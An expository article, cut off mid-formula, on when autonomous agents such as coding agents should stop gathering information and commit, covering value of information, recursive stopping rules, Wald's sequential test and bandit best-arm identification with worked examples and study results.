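# When Should an Autonomous Agent Stop Exploring and Act?

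## What an agent chooses between when it explores or commits

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Examples include a hummingbird moving between flower patches, a person selling a house, and a language model that edits software. Each can usually make a better choice by finding out more first, but this takes time or other resources, and eventually the agent has to act on what it knows. Mathematicians study this problem as optimal stopping, economists as search theory, and psychologists and biologists as the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. It became a practical problem for AI once language models began to work through dozens or hundreds of steps without a person telling them when the job was done.

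A coding agent is a language model with access to a code repository. It reads a bug report, opens files, runs commands and edits the source, then submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. Suppose it has found a plausible fix. It could submit the fix now, run one more test, look for a different fix that might address the cause rather than a symptom, or think longer about what it has already read.

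Real agents often keep working long after they could have submitted a correct patch. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the patch after every step of such runs and later scored each version with the benchmark's official tests, which the agents never see. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from Python projects, successful runs of the open model Qwen3-Coder had their first correct patch at a median of step 30 and ended at a median of step 48. The extra steps are not necessarily all wasted, because when the agent first produces a correct patch, it has not yet confirmed that the patch is correct.

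### Observing, seeking alternatives, thinking

The agent with a plausible fix must decide whether to stop observing, whether to stop seeking alternatives, and whether to stop thinking. Another test would give it a better idea of whether its current patch works. A search for alternatives may turn up a new patch. More thinking would help it work out the implications of facts it already has, but would not add new facts.

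An agent may need to look for other options without needing to check its current one further, or the reverse. The economist Herbert Simon noted in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that a chess player who finds a forced mate generally plays it without worrying whether another move also forces mate. That player doesn't need alternatives but might still check the line again for a mistake. Someone booking a hotel may be sure what the hotel on the screen offers but not know about a better one two pages later. Shen, Bai and colleagues use the hotel case in *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) to argue that reasoning deeply about one listing is no substitute for looking at the others.

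In the runs that Cim and colleagues recorded, agents that stopped late mostly kept observing. After the first correct patch, 48 to 63% of the steps were tests, builds and other checks, and another 15 to 29% were reading files and reviewing changes. In all but one setting, only 2 to 6% were further edits to the source, so these agents seldom tried a different fix.

Researchers disagree about whether thinking counts as gathering information. Shen and colleagues hold that it only reorganises what the agent already has, while Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, class it with asking questions, as "implicit" information seeking. The disagreement is largely about terminology. Only an agent with unlimited computing power would already have drawn every conclusion from its information, so a real agent can learn something by thinking, but thinking cannot replace a missing observation. Shen and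 colleagues tested a small model, Gemma 3 12B, on 62 web tasks. Prompting the model to check again whenever it said it had finished, and letting it take further actions, raised its success rate from about 23% to at least 28%. Spending the same computation on longer thinking, or on sampling several candidate actions at each step, gained less than 3%. Five points on 62 tasks is about three tasks, so the result is better evidence that checking again helps than of how much it helps.

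### Terms for the decision

Exploration covers all three activities. It means taking actions or doing computation mainly to learn something before a later choice. Commitment means choosing an option and acting on it, which ends the search for alternatives at least for a time. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) uses this distinction to model language-model agents. The agent has several exploration actions and a commit action, which produces a final result and ends the episode. When the task is to fix a bug, writing a unit test is exploration and applying a fix is commitment. A stopping rule determines whether the agent continues exploring or commits, based on what it has seen so far. "Submit as soon as the patch is correct" is not a stopping rule for a coding agent, because the agent never sees whether the patch is correct.

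An agent's observations affect its decision through its posterior, the probabilities it assigns after taking those observations into account. Suppose the agent initially gives its patch a 60% chance of being correct, and that 95% of correct patches and 30% of wrong ones would pass its test. Out of 100 such patches, 57 would be correct and pass, and 12 would be wrong and pass. If the patch passes, the posterior probability that it is correct is therefore 57/69, or about 83%.

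Expected value turns those probabilities into a ranking of actions. It is the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability and added up. If a correct patch is worth 10 points, a wrong one costs 20 and submitting nothing is worth 0, then submitting had an expected value of −2 before the test and has one of about +4.8 after it. (Whether yet another test would be worth running depends on the value of information, the expected improvement in the decision before subtracting the test's cost.)

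Budget and horizon are easy to confuse. A budget is an upper limit on steps, tool calls, time or money. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide to running its Claude models in repeated cycles, gives "stop after 5 tries" as an example. The horizon is how long the agent will benefit from what it learns. *Unpacking the Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoff* (Mehlhorn, Newell and colleagues, 2015) describes a visitor who spends a few days in a city and has to decide when to stop trying new restaurants and return to the favourites. On the last evening, the visitor may still have plenty of money for dinner, but finding a better restaurant can't improve later dinners because the trip is ending.

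### Committing once, or choosing again and again

When an agent submits a patch for a bug, it stops searching for a fix. A hummingbird, by contrast, learns how much nectar a group of flowers holds by drinking from them, so it need not finish learning before it starts to feed. It faces the exploration–exploitation trade-off in the strict sense, where exploiting means taking the option that looks best now and exploring means trying one that might turn out better.

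Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, contrast two kinds of trial. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, the participants are patients who need a cure, so every wrong assignment counts. A company comparing formulas for a skin cream can keep testing until its budget runs out, and only the formula it finally sells matters. The disease trial should minimize *cumulative regret*, the sum over all rounds of the gap between the best option's average payoff and that of the option chosen. The cream trial should minimize *simple regret*, the same gap for the final recommendation alone.

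A method that is very good at the first is, in the long run, handicapped at the second. Bubeck and colleagues proved that if a method always keeps its cumulative regret after $n$ rounds within a constant multiple of some function $\varepsilon(n)$, then there are arrangements of the options for which its simple regret is at least

$$\frac{\Delta}{2}\,e^{-D\,\varepsilon(n)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best option and the next best and $D$ is a constant. The best methods for earning achieve $\varepsilon(n) = \ln n$, and the bound then shrinks only as a power of $n$. Testing all the options equally often makes simple regret shrink exponentially. The reason is that a method that earns well soon gives up on options that look poor, and so collects little evidence that could rescue a good one after a run of bad luck. The theorem is about large $n$; with small or moderate numbers of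 rounds, Bubeck and colleagues found that methods built for earning can still give the better recommendation. An agent that will submit one patch, and pays the same for testing a bad candidate as a good one, has reason to spread its tests more widely than an agent that earns from each attempt.

In practice, the two situations overlap. Psychologists can separate them in the "observe-or-bet" tasks that Mehlhorn and colleagues describe, where a participant either watches which of two lights comes on and earns nothing, or bets on a light and gets no feedback. But most real rewards also provide information. Which situation an agent is in also depends on how broadly its task is described. Submitting a patch ends the search for one bug, but the maintainers' reaction may teach an agent with a memory something about the next.

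### What makes an environment open-ended

Unlike the cream company, which has a list of formulas, a coding agent has no list of possible fixes. In an open-ended environment, nobody has listed the options, the best attainable value is unknown, feedback is delayed or noisy, and the world may change while the agent is still exploring. Environments have these features to different degrees, and each feature removes something a simple stopping rule would rely on.

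Simon distinguished the alternatives open to an agent from the smaller set it considers, and observed that an agent that finds nothing satisfactory in the smaller set may look for more. The coding agent's 83% applies only to the patch it has, not to patches it hasn't thought of, so it is far more relevant to deciding when to stop observing than to deciding when to stop looking for alternatives.

Open-endedness has no agreed definition. In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) propose one based on how much an agent needs to know. They define the bit-equivalent of a level of expected reward as the minimum information about the environment that an agent needs to choose an action that reaches that level. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep improving so that the average bit-equivalent of its rewards grows in proportion to time.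 A choice among eight known options is not open-ended, because three bits are enough to identify any of them.

Their example that does qualify amounts to an endless row of switches. Each switch adds a fixed amount to the reward while it is on, and these amounts follow a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. Turning on an untested switch therefore lowers the reward on average, but about 16% of the switches increase it, and the agent never runs out of them. No action is best because there is always another switch that would increase the reward, so the only reason to stop searching is the reward lost by searching. The example is still simple because the reward follows each action immediately and the value of each switch never changes.

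A changing environment is a separate difficulty. The Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of an agent acting step by step, assumes that all its components stay the same throughout the interaction, according to *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026). But an agent comparing flight prices may find that a fare it checked ten minutes ago has gone, so its older observations lose value while it collects new ones.

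### Too early and too late

An agent commits too early when it acts on an option that more exploration would have corrected or replaced. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) built tasks in which committing too early lowers the score. In one, the agent uncovers hidden rewards in a branching tree, one node at a time. Trap branches have high rewards at the start and then hardly improve, while good branches start low and have their highest rewards near their tips. With 36 queries, the older model GPT-5, outside its reasoning mode, found a node worth 58% of the maximum, against 94% for a heuristic of a few lines that picks nodes at random but favors promising branches. With 60 queries, the scores were 77% and 97%. These figures come from a single tree, though runs on 50 trees showed the same general pattern. The models had queries left when they settled on a branch,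 and they used them to go further down it.

An agent that commits too late does extra exploration that either leaves its choice unchanged or makes it worse. Cim and colleagues found that in 1 to 8% of the runs that reached a correct patch, the agent later broke it and submitted a wrong one. More information can do harm even when the agent edits nothing, because extra text in a language model's input may lead it to focus on something irrelevant, as Liu and colleagues point out.

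For a given source of evidence, reducing the risk of committing too early increases the risk of exploring too long. Suppose an agent has seen exactly the same things in 100 runs and correctly estimates an 83% chance that its patch is right. A stopping rule can use only what the agent has seen, so it must treat all 100 runs alike. Submitting would release 17 wrong patches, including any that more work would have repaired, while continuing would mean unnecessary checks in the 83 runs where the patch was already right. Requiring 95% confidence lets fewer wrong patches through but delays more correct ones, and lowering the threshold does the reverse. An agent that must never commit too early has to wait for certainty, which may not come. Better evidence could reduce both errors. For example, a test that fewer wrong patches pass would help separate the 17 wrong patches from the 83 correct ones.

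Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, measured the trade-off between cost and solved tasks by replaying recorded runs of coding agents and working out what each would have submitted if stopped earlier. For the open model Qwen3.6-27B in a simple harness (the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and limits), stopping the first time the agent's own tests passed saved 24 to 31% of the cost and lost up to 3.9 percentage points of solved tasks. Waiting until the same patch had passed twice saved 18 to 23% on tasks not used to design the rule, and lost 1.3 to 1.7 points. These losses are small, and chance could account for a good part of them.

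Across the study, patches that passed the agent's own tests failed the hidden tests in about 30% of runs, but stopping at that point lowered the solve rate by far less than 30 percentage points because most of the failing patches would not have improved. In the same simple harness, Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands after its first pass and then, in 80 to 87% of cases, submitted the patch it already had. Stopping early involves a trade-off only when further exploration would improve the patch. Later edits by DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping it sooner saved money and solved slightly more tasks.

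### What a stopping rule needs to know

Every stopping rule depends on the agent's beliefs, the stakes, the losses from delay, the horizon and the reversibility of the action, even if its designer has set some of these by habit. The posterior represents the agent's beliefs, and the stakes determine how strong those beliefs must be. With the 83% patch from before, raising the penalty for a wrong submission from 20 points to 60 changes the expected value of submitting from +4.8 to about −2.2, even though the evidence is the same. The losses from delay include money and time, and for a language model they tend to grow as the run goes on, because each step is another call over a longer record of what came before. A longer horizon gives the agent more chances to use what it learns. Reversibility matters because a colleague can undo some patches in a minute, but a deleted database may be impossible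 to recover.

An agent rarely has all five. Simon worked out how someone selling a house should set the lowest acceptable price each day, and found that this requires virtually complete information about the offers likely to arrive on every later day. Simon's seller lacks that information, so starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in, "without ever making probability calculations". Simon thought this method good enough for a wide range of practical purposes. More generally, he argued that an agent does not usually know what further search will cost.

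## Weighing one more observation against its cost

An observation helps an agent choose only if some possible result would change what it does. Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, built a theory on this point in *Information Value Theory* (1966). The value of information is the expected value of the best action after the observation, minus the expected value of the best action without it:

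$$\mathrm{VoI}(b) = \sum_o p(o \mid b)\,A(b_o) - A(b).$$

Here $b$ stands for the agent's current probabilities, $A(b)$ for the expected value of the best action under them, $o$ for a possible result, and $b_o$ for the agent's updated probabilities after seeing $o$.

The coding agent gave its patch a 60% chance of being correct, with 10 points for a correct patch, −20 for a wrong one and 0 for submitting nothing. Without a test, its best choice was to submit nothing. The patch has a 69% chance of passing the test, and submitting it after a pass is worth about 4.8 points on average. If the patch fails, the agent submits nothing. The test therefore adds an average of 0.69 × 4.8, or about 3.3 points, and the agent should run it if doing so deducts less than that from its score.

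Now suppose the agent can write more tests that are just as good and whose errors are independent. This is a generous assumption, since tests by the same agent tend to share blind spots. After one pass, a second test is worth 2.0 points, and after two passes, a third is worth 0.4. After three passes, the patch is about 98% likely to be correct, and a fourth test is worth nothing because the agent would submit whatever the result. Even a failure would only lower the probability to 77%, and submitting is the better choice whenever the probability is above two-thirds.

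Seunghan Lee and colleagues found in 2026 that language models spend resources on checks that cannot change their decision (reported in Zhang, 2026, *Seen Is Set in Stone*).

### When a free look does harm

Information never has negative value for an agent that reasons correctly, because the agent can ignore it and act as it would have anyway. This assumes that looking changes only what the agent knows. A laboratory test that uses up the only sample breaks the assumption, and so does opening a message that sends a read receipt.

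Zhang tested whether models notice such cases, using 60 short stories in which an agent may read records and then travel back in time to change something. In one story, a dance can go ahead only if someone loaded a dragon head onto a van, which people forget to do 70% of the time. A photo taken later shows whether the head was loaded. Under one rule, reading the photo only informs the agent, while under the other, whatever the agent has read stays true after it travels back. Reading the photo first under the second rule therefore cuts the chance of success from 100% to 30%.

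Three current models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, played almost perfectly when reading records was harmless. When reading could remove an option, they read the harmful record in 28%, 39% and 56% of episodes, respectively. Sonnet's success rate fell to 67%, compared with 91% for the best policy. DeepSeek Flash read the harmful record only 4% of the time. The other three mostly understood the rule, since after a harmful read they either gave up the change it had blocked or tried it while predicting that it would fail. Adding a note to every record, warning that reading it could make some changes impossible, reduced their harmful reads to between 1% and 6%. The stories are artificial, and the rates shifted when Zhang reworded the rule, but the three models' tendency to treat reading as harmless is clear enough.

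### The recursive stopping equation

The formula for the value of information prices one observation, after which the agent has to act. Usually the agent could also look again. Let $V_n(b)$ be the value of being in state $b$ with up to $n$ observations left, each costing $c$. Then

$$V_n(b) = \max\Big\{A(b),\; -c + \sum_o p(o \mid b)\,V_{n-1}(b_o)\Big\}, \qquad V_0(b) = A(b).$$

The agent compares the value of acting now with the expected value of making one more observation and behaving optimally afterward, minus the cost of that observation. It stops exploring when the value of acting now is at least as large. If it can choose among several observations, it calculates the net value of each and uses the largest in the comparison.

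The agent can solve the problem by working backward. With no observations left, it must act, which gives $V_0$. From $V_0$ it can work out $V_1$, then $V_2$, and so on. *Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments* (Barendregt, Gold and colleagues, 2025) solves a problem of this form for a simulated forager with a fixed number of time steps. At each step, the forager can study which of two food patches is better or commit to one of them. On the last step, another observation has no value because no decision follows it.

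The computation needed for an exact solution grows quickly as the agent looks further ahead. With 10 possible tests that can each pass or fail, looking one step ahead means evaluating 20 outcomes, and looking three steps ahead means evaluating roughly 8,000. This calculation also uses up the agent's time. Many practical systems therefore use a one-step rule. They compare the value of the next observation with its cost and act if the observation isn't worth it.

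### Where the one-step rule fails

Suppose a program crashes because of how two settings combine. Patch A is the right fix if the settings match, and patch B if they differ. Each setting is independently on or off with equal probability. The agent scores 1 for submitting the right patch, -1 for the wrong one, and 0 for submitting nothing. Opening each setting's file subtracts 0.1 from its score.

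Opening one file leaves the two patches equally likely to be right, whatever the agent finds there. The one-step value of information is therefore zero, so an agent following the one-step rule stops and earns nothing. Opening both files identifies the right patch with certainty, for a net gain of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. An agent using the recursive equation finds this plan by looking two steps ahead.

Looking two steps ahead is not always enough either. Sengupta (2026), in *Depth or Description?*, proved that if no set of fewer than $k$ answers changes any option's probability of being right, then an agent looking fewer than $k$ steps ahead will, at the start, rate asking as no better than stopping. For example, if the right patch depends on whether an odd number of three settings are on, an agent looking two steps ahead stops immediately and forgoes 0.7.

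A milder version of the same mistake occurs in the sequence of tests. The fourth test was worth nothing alone. But if it fails, a fifth becomes worth running, because two failures would bring the probability down to about 20% and the agent would then withhold the patch. Together the two tests are worth about 0.18 points before costs. At 0.1 points per test, an agent using the one-step rule stops after three passes, while one using the recursive equation runs a fourth test. The mistake loses only about 0.07 points, so a one-step rule can still be reasonable to use even though it is sometimes wrong.

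Sengupta tested whether longer lookahead helps on nine real datasets, including medical records and handwritten digits. Programs could observe up to three features before predicting a label. Looking three features ahead instead of two improved the score by 0.010, with an interval from −0.013 to 0.032, and the gain came from two of the datasets. This supports shallow lookahead for similar problems, but not necessarily for debugging, where causes may interact more.

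A repair that takes less computation is to score each observation by how much it reveals about the hidden cause. In the two-settings example, opening one file reduces the possible combinations from four to two, even though it doesn't favor either patch. Sengupta proved that whenever anything is worth asking, at least one question is informative about the cause on its own, provided that the cause determines the right decision and the answers are independent once the cause is known.

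This score also rewards useless facts. Sengupta added an irrelevant question with four equally likely answers and let the description of the cause include its answer. That question carried two bits of information, while each setting carried one. A program allowed two questions asked the irrelevant one first. The one question left was not enough to identify the cause, and the program's earnings fell to zero.

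Seeking information for its own sake can still work fairly well. In the simulated foraging task of Barendregt and colleagues, a forager that maximized information earned slightly less on average than one that maximized reward, but its earnings varied less. Almost everything the forager could learn in this task was relevant to finding food.

### Three boxes and one prize

Ding and colleagues tested whether a language model can carry out the recursive calculation itself. One of three boxes holds a prize worth 1, and the agent knows how likely each box is to hold it. At each turn it either commits to a box, which ends the game, or checks one. Every check multiplies the eventual reward by a discount factor $g$ between 0 and 1. (This is a variant of a problem by the economist Martin Weitzman, whose own solution gives each box a reservation value, the value in hand at which opening it is just worth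 the cost.)

Let the probabilities be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and let $g = 0.6$. Committing to the first box is worth 0.50. If the agent checks it instead, it finds the prize half the time. The other half of the time, the remaining boxes have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the best it can do from there is worth 0.6. Checking first is therefore worth

$$0.6 \times (0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6) = 0.48,$$

and the agent should commit. With $g = 0.9$, delay is cheap, and after an empty first box it pays to check again. The remaining two boxes are then worth 0.9, so checking first is worth 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.855, far more than the 0.50 from committing.

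In their main text, Ding and colleagues state the optimal rule as committing when the top probability exceeds $g$. At $g = 0.6$, that rule would have the agent check, because its top probability is only 0.5, and checking would lose 0.02. Their appendix gives the full recursion, and they scored the model against that. The short rule is exact for two boxes, where a single check always locates the prize and is worth exactly $g$. With three boxes, a check may not locate the prize, so it is worth less than $g$ and the agent should commit at a lower probability, about 0.47 in this example. The short rule never makes the agent commit too early, but it sometimes makes it check too much.

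Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, played 100 of these games with discount factors from 0 to 1. Its play matched the optimal policy in 23% of games when the prompt left out the probabilities and in 94% when the prompt included them. Ding and colleagues use the name Calibrate-Then-Act for the method of supplying such probabilities before the agent decides.

Most of that gap comes from missing information. The optimal first move is always to check or commit to the most probable box, and an agent that hasn't been told which box that is will pick it about one time in three. Even a perfect reasoner could therefore match the optimal policy in only about 33% of games. Without the probabilities, it would earn an average reward of about 0.50 over these discount factors. Qwen3-8B earned 0.476 without them, a shortfall that chance could easily explain in 100 games. With the probabilities it earned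 0.625, close to the optimal policy's 0.649.

In one recorded game, the boxes had probabilities of 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28, and the discount factor was 0.2. The model did not know the probabilities, so it treated the boxes as equally likely. It calculated that committing was worth 0.333 and checking 0.133, and decided to commit at once. Its arithmetic was right and committing at once was the optimal kind of move, but it had no way to tell which box to choose.

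But the model couldn't make good use of the probabilities without reasoning. When they were in the prompt but its thinking mode was off, agreement was only 20%. In the same recorded game, this version checked the 4% box first and the 68% box second, by which time a prize was worth only 0.04. So the experiment is good evidence that a small model can do this calculation when given the right numbers. Outside a game, getting those numbers is harder than doing the calculation.

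### Looking up an answer

In the second experiment, the model had to estimate the probabilities from its own confidence. Ding and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B 1,000 questions about obscure facts. It could answer immediately or first retrieve a document, which multiplied its reward by a factor between 0.1 and 0.65. Retrieving is the better choice when the chance of answering correctly with the document, times that factor, exceeds the chance of answering correctly without it.

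The model's stated confidence was a poor guide to its chance of answering correctly without help. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.618. Since the model answered only about 23% of the questions correctly without help, most of the error must have been overconfidence. Ding and colleagues used separate questions to fit a curve from stated confidence to actual accuracy, which cut the error to 0.029.

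| Policy | Questions with retrieval | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always retrieve | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model without thinking | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Model with thinking | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Thinking plus recalibrated confidence | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

The model with recalibrated confidence retrieved slightly more often overall, but it was better at retrieving when the cost of retrieval was low and answering directly when it was high. Its advantage of 0.010 over ordinary thinking is small, and Ding and colleagues report no significance test.

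A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't. For example, a model that gave its confidence as 23% every time would be almost perfectly calibrated. It could still retrieve whenever the discount factor was above about 0.39, and would earn roughly 0.26. Both thinking versions earned more, which suggests that their confidence partly reflected which questions they could answer.

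### Testing before running code

The third experiment is closest to what a coding agent does. The model had to answer a question about a data file, starting with only the file's name. To read the file correctly, it needed to know which character separated the columns, which type of quotation mark the file used, and whether to skip the first row. It could run a test that revealed one of these, or guess all three and run its code. Ding and colleagues varied the penalty for running code from half the penalty for a test to four times that penalty.

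When running code carries a small penalty, a sensible agent sometimes runs it on a good guess, without testing first. The untrained model never did this, and neither did a version that Ding and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model toward the actions that earned more reward. Training improved the model's performance on the task, raising its average reward from 0.229 to 0.259, but it still ran at least one test before its first attempt at the code, whatever the penalty.

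Ding and colleagues then trained a tiny separate model to predict the format from the file name, and put its predictions in the prompt during reinforcement learning. The resulting agent sometimes ran code first, more often when the penalty for running code was low, and received a reward of 0.268. It did better than ordinary reinforcement learning by a statistically significant margin at the two lowest penalties, but no better at the two highest, where testing first is reasonable anyway.

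The predictions were right only 67% of the time, about as well as anyone could do, because the formats were partly random. Worse predictions lowered the reward gradually. With equal probabilities for every format it was 0.251. With predictions that were confidently wrong it fell to 0.203, well below what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with no predictions at all. An agent that acts on its probabilities is exposed to errors in them, and for a new repository nobody has 1,400 labelled examples from which to learn them, as the predictor had here. (Supplying probabilities is also only one way to train an agent to stop well.)

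### Asking before shooting

In all three of these experiments, the possible observations were on a list. An agent that asks questions in ordinary language has to invent them, and a bad question wastes a turn even if asking was the right decision. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* with a cooperative version of Battleship. A captain searches for four ships hidden on an 8 × 8 grid. On each turn, the captain either fires at a square or asks a yes-or-no question of a partner who sees the whole board. The captain has at most 40 shots and 15 questions, and asking a question doesn't use up a shot. Forty-two people played 126 games, and three language models, all now superseded, played on the same boards.

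The researchers also wrote three calculations that a model could use in place of its own judgment. All three rely on a large sample of boards consistent with what the captain has seen. The first takes several questions the model proposes and picks the one expected to reveal the most about the board. The second fires at the square most likely to contain a ship. The third is a one-step rule for choosing between asking and shooting. The captain asks if the expected chance of a hit after the answer, multiplied by 0.95, exceeds the best chance now. Suppose the best square has a 40% chance, and a question is equally likely to lead to a best square of 60% or of 30%. The average is 45%, or about 43% after the discount, which is still above 40%, so the captain asks.

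The targeting score below runs from 0 to 1 and rewards hitting all the ships with few misses. A question is redundant if the captain could already have worked out the answer.

| Captain | Targeting score | Questions per game | Redundant questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.615 | 8.2 | 2.8% |
| Program that never asks | 0.614 | 0 | none |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.367 | 14.9 | 18.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.450 | 14.1 | 14.6% |
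| GPT-5 | 0.716 | 8.0 | 0.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout with all three calculations | 0.764 | 15.0 | 0% |
| GPT-4o with all three calculations | 0.782 | 15.0 | 0% |

The program that never asks questions fires at the square most likely to be a hit, and it did as well as people who asked eight questions a game. It easily beat the two weaker models, although they used nearly all their questions. Those models mainly struggled to use the answers well. Better questions alone raised their scores by less than 0.03, while better shots alone raised them by about 0.3.

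Comparing only captains that calculate their shots gives a fairer measure of how much the questions helped. Without questions, the score was 0.614. With the models' own questions, it was 0.685 for Llama 4 Scout and 0.727 for GPT-4o, and with the selected questions it was 0.741 and 0.753. The one-step rule for when to ask added another 0.02 to 0.03. It spread the questions over the game, so that later ones could build on the results of earlier shots. It didn't reduce the number of questions, which would have been pointless when asking carried no penalty.

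In simulated matches, Llama 4 Scout beat human players 82% of the time with all three calculations, up from 8% without them. With the calculations, it also beat GPT-5 in 67% of matches, at about 1% of GPT-5's cost. GPT-5 gained little from better questions or shots, so it was probably already doing something similar. The method depends on generating possible boards. Grand and colleagues could program this by hand because the rules of Battleship are simple, but nobody can list the possible causes of an unfamiliar bug that way.

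Asking a real user questions also takes up their time and patience. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had agents weigh the expected benefit of a clarifying question against that burden, in tasks that included medical diagnosis and flight booking. Without any tuning, the agents matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives. Their largest advantage, 1.36 points of utility, came when questions placed a high burden on the user.

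## Setting a confidence threshold among known options

An agent can weigh the benefit of an observation against the resources it uses only if somebody has measured both in the same units. A designer who can't say how many points a mistake should lose may still be able to say how often the agent may be wrong. The agent then gathers evidence until its confidence reaches a threshold based on that error rate. The statistician Abraham Wald pioneered this approach for quality control, according to *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which applies it to evaluating language models.

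### Wald's sequential test

Suppose a fix is either right or wrong, and the agent considers both equally likely. It has a noisy test that passes 70% of the time if the fix is right and 30% of the time if it is wrong, and each run is independent of the others. Wald's sequential probability ratio test then works as follows:

1. Run the test. Divide the probability of the result if the fix is right by its probability if the fix is wrong. A pass gives 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and a failure gives 3/7.
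2. Multiply the current odds that the fix is right by that number.
3. Accept the fix if the odds have reached an upper threshold, reject it if they have fallen to a lower one, and otherwise run the test again.

Each failure cancels one pass, so the odds that the fix is right depend only on the lead, which is the number of passes minus the number of failures. A lead of $d$ gives odds of $(7/3)^d$ to 1. A lead of three gives odds of 12.7 to 1, or about a 93% chance that the fix is right, whether it came from three straight passes or from ten passes and seven failures. If the agent also rejects the fix when failures lead by three, it is wrong about 7% of the time, whether it accepts or rejects.

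Each test moves the lead toward the correct answer by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. When the agent stops, it has a lead of three for the correct answer 92.7% of the time and for the wrong answer 7.3% of the time, so the average lead toward the correct answer is 2.56. Reaching that takes an average of 2.56/0.4, or 6.4 tests. Waiting for a lead of four cuts the error rate to about 3% but takes an average of 9.3 tests.

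The agent would need 19 tests to get the same 3% error rate if it ran a fixed number and went with the majority result. The sequential test saves so many tests because many cases are easy. About a quarter of its runs end after four tests, but a few go past 19, so an agent with a budget also needs a rule for what to do if the budget runs out before a run ends.

The best threshold can be higher than the point at which acting becomes worthwhile. With the scoring used earlier, acting becomes worthwhile at a probability of two-thirds, but the agent may do better by continuing to test past that probability if tests require few resources.

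Evidence beyond the threshold is no use. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) shows this for a system that asks several language models the same yes-or-no question and adds up the evidence from their answers. In the paper's example, all the models have the same price and speed. The total is 10, and the system can stop if it falls to −25. A "no" from one model would bring the total to −20, which is not enough, while a "no" from another would bring it to −35, which is further than necessary. The best model to ask is one whose "no" would bring the total to exactly −25. At a different total, another model would be the best choice.

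### Stopping as soon as the numbers look good

An agent using Wald's test can check the evidence after every result because the test's thresholds account for repeated checks. The error rate of a fixed-size test holds only if the agent looks once, at the end.

Suppose an agent plans to run the same noisy test ten times and submit the fix if at least six runs pass. A wrong fix gets that many passes 4.7% of the time. If the agent instead checks the tally after the fifth run and each later one, and submits as soon as at least 60% of the runs so far have passed, a wrong fix meets that threshold 17.8% of the time. Most of the increase comes from the first check, since a wrong fix passes at least three of its first five runs 16.3% of the time. Most of those fixes would have dropped below 60% by the tenth run.

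Statisticians call this problem optional stopping. A 60% pass rate is stronger evidence after more runs. Three passes out of five is a lead of one, which makes the fix 70% likely to be right, while six out of ten is a lead of two, which makes it 84% likely. The agent is treating these results as equally strong evidence. An agent that tracks the posterior avoids this error because the posterior accounts for the amount of evidence, whatever made the agent stop. But the posterior is only reliable if its inputs are correct. If the test runs all miss the same kind of bug, a lead of three may be little stronger evidence than a lead of one.

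*Knowing When to Stop* distinguishes rules that stop when the evidence favors one hypothesis strongly enough from rules that stop when an estimate is precise enough. Aiming for precision makes sense when reporting a model's accuracy, but it can be wasteful for an agent that only has to choose, because the agent can pick an obviously better option without scoring it precisely.

### Finding the best of several options

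With more than two hypotheses, the usual model is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. Each option, or arm, gives noisy rewards around an average unknown to the agent. Best-arm identification is the task of finding the option with the highest average, and it has two versions. With fixed confidence, the designer sets an acceptable error rate, and the agent tries to identify the best option within that error rate using as few samples as possible. With a fixed budget, the designer sets the number of samples, and the agent divides them among the options to make its final choice as good as possible. The skin-cream company described earlier has a fixed budget, so its agent decides what to test next but not when to stop.

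The number of samples an agent needs depends mainly on the gap between the best option and its rivals. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many. Wald's test shows the same pattern. With pass rates of 60% and 40%, a lead of six would give an error of about 8% and take 25 tests on average, compared with 6.4 tests for a similar error when the rates were 70% and 30%.

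For two options with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, the most efficient method needs a total of about

$$\frac{8}{\Delta^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

samples when the gap $\Delta$ is unknown and the permitted error rate $\delta$ is small, according to Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*. At an error rate of 1%, that is about 150 samples for a gap of 0.5 and about 15,000 for a gap of 0.05. Yet a mistake with the smaller gap loses only a tenth as much each time the agent uses the option. An agent that insists on finding the best option therefore spends most where the choice matters least. Designers can avoid this by letting it stop once it is confident that an option is within some tolerance of the best.

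A common method for choosing among many options is successive elimination. The agent tests all remaining options in turn and drops any that are no longer plausibly the best. Poor options are dropped early, so later tests mostly compare close contenders.

### Exploring first, then committing

An agent that will use its choice many times should keep its cumulative regret low. Over a horizon of $T$ rounds, that is

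$$R(T) = T\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{A_t}\Big],$$

where $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best option and $\mu_{A_t}$ that of the option chosen in round $t$. An explore-then-commit agent with two options tries each of them $n$ times and then uses whichever did better for the remaining $T - 2n$ rounds. Its regret is

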